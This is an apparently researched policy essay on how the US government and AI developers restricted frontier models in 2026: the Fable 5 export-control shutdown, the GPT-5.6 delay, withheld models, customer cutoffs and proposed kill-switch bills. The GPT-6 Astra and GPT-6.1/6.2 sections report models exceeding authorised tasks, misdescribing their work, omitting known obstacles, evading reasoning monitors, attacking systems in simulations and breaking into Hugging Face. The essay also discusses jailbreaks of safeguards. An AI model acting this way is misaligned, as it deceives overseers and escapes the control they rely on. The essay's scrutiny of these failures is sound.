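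But Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so a complete failure of its safeguards would add a great deal of risk. The government's stronger argument is that the Amazon report was a warning about the safeguards in general. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

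Anthropic replies that it designed its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks behaviour within this margin but nothing clearly harmful. The company classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The margin is a sensible design, and a breach of it is only weak evidence, though still some, that the rest will fail. The British testers' progress towards a universal jailbreak is more worrying, because they got the model to take malicious steps. An official who knew of both findings on 12 June could reasonably have wanted more testing, even without believing Sacks's version.

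Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed a four-criterion scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column below applies the scale to the Amazon finding, for which Anthropic did not publish a score.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives the user much more than existing tools can | Low on Anthropic's tests, high on the administration's account |
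| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Narrow according to Anthropic, very broad according to the administration |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort | Unclear, since a demonstration of one exploit is not a complete attack |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | Researchers found it within days, but reported it privately |

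The scale shows that the two sides disagree mostly about capability gain and breadth, which independent testers could measure if they had access to the Amazon report and the models.

Anthropic has not yet explained how to combine the four scores, and the method could change the result. A simple, widely known jailbreak that produced only textbook information would score high on ease and discoverability, so it might look fairly serious if officials added the scores together. Officials should probably consider capability gain first, so that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot justify a recall, however easy it is to use.

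The scale also rates one jailbreak at a time, so it could miss a series of minor failures that together point to weak safeguards. Most importantly, it covers how urgently developers should respond but not when a government may withdraw a model. Developers have an interest in setting the threshold for withdrawal high, so someone else should set it.

### A private order against one company

The public learned the contents of Lutnick's letter because journalists obtained it. Without the leak, people would have had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's account. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

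Officials had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, but not the standard for lifting the restriction. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick which criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. Officials could have answered both questions without helping hackers. Lutnick's second letter restored Mythos 5 to some users because Commerce had found "appropriate safeguards", as Axios paraphrased it, but it remained unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns.

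Commerce was also slow to explain why it had chosen Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a rule grounded in national security would have applied to other models with the same abilities. Many people suspected a grudge, because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe.

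The White House made a request to OpenAI two weeks later, so officials were evidently worried about other companies' models too, and a grudge is less likely to be the whole explanation. But OpenAI received its request before releasing its model, while Anthropic faced criminal penalties three days after releasing its own. If Anthropic's model was more dangerous or its managers were less cooperative, Commerce should have said so and produced some evidence.

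The nationality rule was the worst part of the order. R Street points out that people can sign up for an AI service with an email address and disguise their location with widely available software. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. The rule therefore could not have stopped a determined spy, but it forced a shutdown for everyone else. Axios reported that the shutdown also weakened allies' cyber defences. R Street expects other governments to conclude that they need their own AI systems, because the US government can cut them off without giving a reason.

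### The case for acting that Friday

Sacks's account may have been wrong, but some officials presumably believed it. By that account, the public had access to a model with exceptional hacking ability, and its developer had refused to withdraw it. An attacker could do permanent damage within days, while an ordinary regulation might take months. No statute clearly gave the government power to block an American model, and the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary process. Export law was the only tool officials thought they could use that evening.

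The order was also reversible, since Anthropic could restore the model as quickly as it had removed it. By contrast, Hoefer points out that nobody can "un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A short recall on incomplete evidence can be the right decision even if later tests show that the model was safe.

This is a good argument for a pause of a few days. It gets weaker with time because officials can reduce the uncertainty that justifies the pause. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the letter, according to iTnews' source. Testers could have compared Fable 5 with older models early in the first week. If they did and found what Anthropic found, the remaining reason to keep the model offline was the possibility of a broader jailbreak, and Commerce should have told the company so.

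The most important disputed fact is whether officials tried a milder measure first. Sacks says they did. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and the members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had offered the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily. The government had a strong reason to compel Anthropic if the company refused to fix a serious fault, but a much weaker one if officials' request gave it only a few hours and no written evidence.

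Commerce also had a less restrictive option for Mythos 5. It could have approved a list of organisations on the first day instead of waiting until 26 June, which would have kept the model available to Americans who defend power grids and banks. For Fable 5, it could have required Anthropic to block the reported behaviour or send such requests to an older model, as the company eventually did. A full shutdown was necessary only if officials had good evidence that the safeguards had failed more broadly.

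For later cases, Mayer Brown suggests a public control that sets a technical threshold for every developer, using a temporary category that already exists in export law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI judge the models and that BIS impose restrictions only on a written finding from CAISI. In an emergency, the finding could be a single page and still give the developer something specific to answer. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that CAISI is short of money and lacks a confirmed director, and warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can lead to enforcement.

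On 30 June, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these promises as a continuation of existing work, and some of them would probably make future releases safer. But Lutnick had cited the company's commitment to cooperate on standards and releases when he eased the order, so Anthropic was hardly negotiating freely.

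Other developers have probably noticed the order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that any company tempted to ignore the voluntary process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

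## The US request that delayed GPT-5.6

Two weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, OpenAI held back its new GPT-5.6 models because US officials asked it to. Nobody ordered the delay, so whether the government kept the models off the market or OpenAI chose to wait depends on how freely the company agreed.

### Thirteen days of limited access

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to a source who spoke to Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic its order, also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday 24 June. That Friday, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public.

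Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had to approve each customer. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. In its announcement, the company wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

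OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected limits this tight. Altman called the preview "bad news" in a post and wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". The general release followed on 9 July.

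Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026). He may have meant changes to the models, their safeguards or only the release plan. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

### Why officials intervened

Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the capability claim. The company reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. It judged that Sol fell short of its "Critical" level for cyber risk, but cited the limits of such tests as a reason for a phased release, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's open launch.

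The reasons for the request apply more to Sol than to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI also held back. OpenAI described Terra as roughly matching GPT-5.5, its previous model, at half the price. All three versions did better on another hacking test when given more computing effort, so officials had some reason to examine them all. But if Terra could do little that GPT-5.5 could not, restricting it removed little risk, and a narrower request would have covered only Sol.

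### The order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

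Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a previous draft allowed 90 days, and reports suggested that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

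The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no time limit on the next stage, when only those partners have the model. A developer could therefore give officials the 30 days and still wait months for a sign that it could sell the model to everyone else. GPT-5.6 was at this later stage during its 13-day preview.

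Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section may be read as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws. A White House official overstated this limit in telling Axios that the order bars any such requirement. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' other powers, so Commerce did not breach the order by using export law against Anthropic. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that found the framework compulsory in practice could not sue under section 3(c).

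Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing or new statute to support it, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. If so, making the framework voluntary avoided a legal obstacle as well as a political one.

### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by its early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The White House went through it with invited companies on 4 August and planned not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

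Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, developers must limit employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets testers examine something close to the final product, but a serious fault found so late is more likely to delay the launch.

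In September, sources told Axios that it was still unclear who reviews the models or how a company should approach the government (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as officials telling industry "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that has not seen it cannot plan around it.

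The framework excludes open models. This is an odd gap, because testing before release matters more for open weights, which nobody can withdraw later, than for a closed model like GPT-5.6. The exclusion is less dangerous for now because the best open models have generally been somewhat less capable than the best closed ones.

Outsiders also cannot reliably tell which models have gone through the framework since August. The order does not require the government or developers to disclose reviews, and CAISI's public reports are reportedly halted while agencies implement the order (Gizmodo). A model released on schedule may have passed a review, or its developer may have declined one. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed.

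Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. But officials could still publish who conducts a review, how long it can last and how a company may object.

### Persuasion and coercion

American courts have often dealt with officials who ask for something they could not lawfully order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent a book distributor lists of publications it found objectionable. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer later visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court treated the scheme as unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled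 threats" of prosecution.

The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider four factors, none decisive by itself: the official's wording and tone, their power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message referred to consequences.

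Reports differ on how the request to OpenAI was worded. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say he called Altman to warn him against releasing it without prior approval. Both accounts are second-hand, and the concern Axios describes could easily have sounded like a warning to the person hearing it.

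The two White House offices had no power to block a model, just as the Rhode Island commission had no power to ban a book. Lutnick could at least try to block one, because he oversees export licences. He had used them against Anthropic twelve days before he spoke to Altman.

OpenAI does not claim that anyone threatened it. It described its decision as voluntary, and Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth". These statements are evidence that there was no threat, though a company that felt threatened might well say the same. No public evidence shows that an official mentioned a penalty, but Fable 5 was still offline that week, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing without being told.

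The White House denies that OpenAI needed permission. Its official said that none is "required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". If officials had told Altman this in writing on 24 June, it would have been strong evidence that they were trying to persuade OpenAI. But the official said it publicly in July, when OpenAI's wait was almost over.

Some of OpenAI's cooperation was almost certainly voluntary. It had a testing agreement with CAISI dating from 2024, and it was working with officials on this release before Anthropic's shutdown. On the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder also suspects a commercial motive, since large companies can afford such tests more easily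 than small ones.

OpenAI's consent to the customer list is much more doubtful. The company had not expected that condition and objected to it publicly. It said it accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it thought refusing would delay the company longer. It may only have feared a slower review, but it had also just seen a competitor lose two models in an evening, so its acceptance could have been sensible without being freely given.

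OpenAI might lose a lawsuit even if it proved coercion. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern officials who try to suppress speech, whereas officials wanted GPT-5.6 delayed because of what it could do to computers. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. OpenAI could make the simpler argument that no statute let the government restrict the release, but the government would answer that it had not restricted it.

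Customers could try to sue instead, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books* after the distributor complied. They would have to show that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected social media users' claims because they could not sufficiently link the platforms' decisions to official pressure. OpenAI's customers would have better evidence, because OpenAI itself attributed the limit to the government's request. But the restriction would probably have ended before a judge ruled, as with Legion's suit over Fable 5.

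### A request compared with an order

The request had advantages over the order against Fable 5. Altman and Lutnick spoke on Wednesday, and the preview opened on Friday. Officials could let in more companies without amending a legal document, and the restriction could end without anyone withdrawing an order. The request also came before release, so no customer lost a model it had already built a product on. Meanwhile, OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks.

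Delaying the release still had drawbacks. OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. David Sacks, who had called the Fable 5 jailbreak a grave danger, warned that restricting access to leading American models could undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The 20 chosen companies also got a head start on their competitors, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

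A short delay may well have been justified despite that drawback, but this is hard to check without any record. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was vague, but lawyers could at least compare it with the law he cited. OpenAI's customers had no such document. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' warning that an informal system with no published criteria or appeal lets the government decide which companies reach the market, and leaves those it keeps out without recourse. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly grant early access to one political party's national committee before an election and refuse the other's. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this under the present arrangement.

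The think tank also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power, with disclosure and judicial review. Even without a statute, officials could improve their requests by putting each one in writing, naming the capability that worries them, setting an end date and promising not to penalize refusal. If they won't promise that, they should issue an order that a court can review.

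## Developers that withhold their own models or cut off customers

OpenAI attributed the limits on GPT-5.6 to the government. In three other decisions in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they held back models on their own initiative. Developers also choose their customers. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies, and OpenAI tried to cut off a coding tool after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. Refusing a particular buyer is easier to abuse than holding back a model, because holding back a model treats most of the public alike.

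### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to nearly 50 organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

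According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. That bug is good evidence of the model's ability, because many capable people had had the chance to find it. The total is harder to check, since Anthropic could not safely describe flaws that had not yet been fixed.

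*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives a reason for scepticism by comparing the launch with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of disinformation and spam. The fear drew attention to GPT-2, and society coped with its much more capable successors. The article accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The comparison is weak on the main point because OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic had a model that found real flaws and wrote working attacks.

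Anthropic never reversed the decision, but it loosened the restriction. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, and about a week later it released Fable 5, which gave the general public similar abilities with safeguards. The company had said from the start that it did not plan to make this model generally available but wanted people eventually to use models of its class safely, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*.

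The safeguards were much lighter for the partners. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, explains that the company's classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block anything. Safety therefore depended on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners keeping their access secure.

### How a test result becomes a release decision

The leading developers have written policies, usually called safety frameworks, that connect what a model can do with what the company must do before releasing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works roughly like this:

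1. The company lists kinds of severe harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defines levels of capability for each.
2. Staff test the model and judge which level it has reached.
3. At the "High" level, the company may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have sufficient safeguards while it is still developing the model.
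4. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are needed. The company's top management makes the decision.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical if it decides that it has met a higher standard of protection. The framework is precise about capability but much vaguer about what "sufficiently" means, and release depends on that word. The framework is also an internal policy, so OpenAI can rewrite it.

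### GPT-6 Astra

Under these rules, OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

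OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen that benchmark's flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra solved part of it using two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer when the browser opened a file.

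Risk during development also mattered under the framework. OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely, and it held back some larger training runs until 28 August.

OpenAI then released Astra without its strongest cyber functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, got Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow within days. The public can use a limited version of the same model, so the restriction depends on the safeguards working.

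How well these safeguards work is debatable. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. The real odds should be much worse for the attacker, who would also have to get past other filters and account monitoring. OpenAI does not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

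The evidence about Astra's conduct conflicts. In OpenAI tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The tests differed, so both results may be correct, but they suggest that a developer can sincerely reach a favourable conclusion partly because it designed the test.

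OpenAI later tightened access. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it planned to relax its refusals of cybersecurity requests only for a smaller group that it had approved separately.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model handled users' instructions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model misdescribed what it had done or went beyond its authorised task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

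Jain called this a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that persists is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

Jain's reported remarks do not include failure rates or say what standard the model had to meet. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The missing details matter because OpenAI's official report on the new model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

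That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have largely repaired the fault, or it may have accepted more of it than before. Outsiders cannot tell which without comparable figures for both models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the programs that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that similar scores may hide a decline, which is plausible but unproven.

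### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

A framework is most useful when it commits a company to something it will later be tempted not to do. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

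Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company now publishes plans for its safety work and regular risk reports in place of the old pledge.

The change weakened the pledge in two ways. First, the condition used to concern only Anthropic's own models and safeguards, but it now also depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, which the company has to estimate and cannot control. Second, the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Mowshowitz notes that by November the best Anthropic and OpenAI models were about level on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

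Yet Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that month, so its managers were evidently willing to stop even though they had not promised to. But customers, rivals and governments could not have counted on the pause, and a company that pauses only by its own choice can resume whenever it chooses.

### Refusing customers because of their owners

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. It already refused customers inside those countries, but foreign subsidiaries of companies based there could still buy. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's could force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that foreign armed forces might use its models. It also argued that the companies could use distillation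 to build competing models.

Anthropic justifies the policy mainly by citing a danger, an argument that closely resembles the one American judges accepted against Kaspersky and TikTok. Its complaint about distillation is partly commercial, since the competition would hurt the company. But Amodei has put the revenue lost to the policy at several hundred million dollars, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely, although the figure comes from the company itself.

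The 50% rule is crude. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access although nobody suspects it of wrongdoing, while a company with 49% Chinese ownership may keep it. But Anthropic published the rule and applies it to every company in the same position, and a customer that changes its ownership can regain access.

OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to a single customer, Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end supply on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI,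 had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

These are specific claims about past conduct, and an outsider can look up the sworn admission, but most of the claims concern broken contracts. OpenAI mentioned danger only briefly, saying that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra. It immediately refused Cursor access to future models but let the company keep the existing ones for eleven more weeks, the longest notice the contract allowed. The long notice was considerate to programmers, and it suggests that OpenAI saw no urgent threat.

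OpenAI also stood to gain from the withdrawal. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) called model access a "competitive instrument" and argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Musk had also sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost because he filed too late. These other possible motives make it hard to give the safety argument much weight.

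When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. One unconfirmed suggestion is that it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

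If stricter terms were enough in December, OpenAI could probably have asked for them in August instead of announcing a complete withdrawal. Under the contract, however, it had to give notice within a limited time after a change of owner or lose the option to cancel. The notice may also have led SpaceX to accept the terms, much as Italy's block led OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

### The freedom not to sell

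A business may normally choose its customers without giving a reason. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised this freedom for a seller that is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A customer refused by one developer can go to another, and Cursor's users could even keep using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly. A state needs a much better justification than a business does, because it can stop everyone from selling to the excluded party and can punish those who disobey.

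This argument gets weaker as customers have fewer alternatives. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserved their most capable cyber configurations for users they had vetted. A hospital that none of the three approves cannot buy an equivalent elsewhere. The few companies that decide who gets the best tool for finding software flaws also influence whose flaws get fixed first, and criminals will look for the flaws that remain.

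The choice of partners may still be sensible. Apple and Microsoft make software that billions of people use, so fixing flaws in it protects many people who never use the model. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. But the first partners included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic. They would belong on almost any list of important software companies, so their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism, but published selection criteria would make it easier to show that there was none.

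Restrictions also obstruct defenders who have ordinary access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak into two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adjusted to their work, and Red gives access to models trained for security research. This is better than a single list of favoured companies, because a defender can seek the level of access its work requires.

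None of this means a developer should have to release a model it considers dangerous. But once it offers the model to some defenders, it should publish the conditions for access, give reasons when it refuses an applicant, and let someone who did not make the original decision reconsider it. An ordinary software company would find these requirements excessive, but they are a modest burden for a company that controls one of three such tools, especially as OpenAI already has to review applicants.

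### Whether private restraint is enough

Developers can act before a government knows there is a problem. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at launch, whereas the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 only after its release. Developers also see failures during training that outsiders learn about later, if at all. They don't need a statute to withhold a model, which matters in the United States, where officials had to stretch export law to block one.

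Relying on the developer's knowledge makes the decision hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI chose most of the tests it used to justify releasing Astra, and it disclosed even less about GPT-6.1. An outside body with access to the models could confirm the results without taking over the decision.

The more familiar objection is that developers act out of self-interest. A developer can present a product as too powerful to sell, or describe a quarrel with a competitor as a concern about safety. It can also release a risky model because it needs the money. But developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched a new model and just before its own developer conference, when a release would have been most valuable. At the time, Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety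 checks. Private restraint may work partly because companies expect harsher restrictions to be imposed on them if they show none.

When a developer withholds a model, rivals may still release a similar one. Less than three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a roughly comparable model in GPT-5.6. One developer's restraint therefore delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it. A delay is still useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues on this basis for giving them the best models before attackers have them. However, a three-month head start will do little for an organisation that receives a thousand reports of flaws and has the staff to fix only fifty.

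## Bills that would let the US government block a model

Unlike a single developer, the government could keep both a dangerous model and its rivals off the market. But Congress had written no statute for that purpose when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. The Institute for Law & AI called that order a "de facto licensing regime" and a reason for federal legislation. Members of both parties have since proposed letting the government block a model, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

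### Who could stop a model, and on what ground

The most detailed emergency power is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill lists three kinds of incident:

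- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to slow or shut down their systems. It would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so, but only after an incident outside structured testing. An incident would qualify if a model resisted a shutdown or hid its abilities from a monitoring system, even if no one was hurt, or if its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require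 Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". That description is broader than the bill, which requires an incident and not just the ability to cause harm.

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill may not cover that break-in, since the agents were in a test when they escaped. Its revenue threshold is also badly drafted. Read literally, the bill covers a company only if the technology in question earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a new model could be exempt for months. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

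In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, with safeguards to stop officials using it to favour particular companies. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and no other agency could suspend a model.

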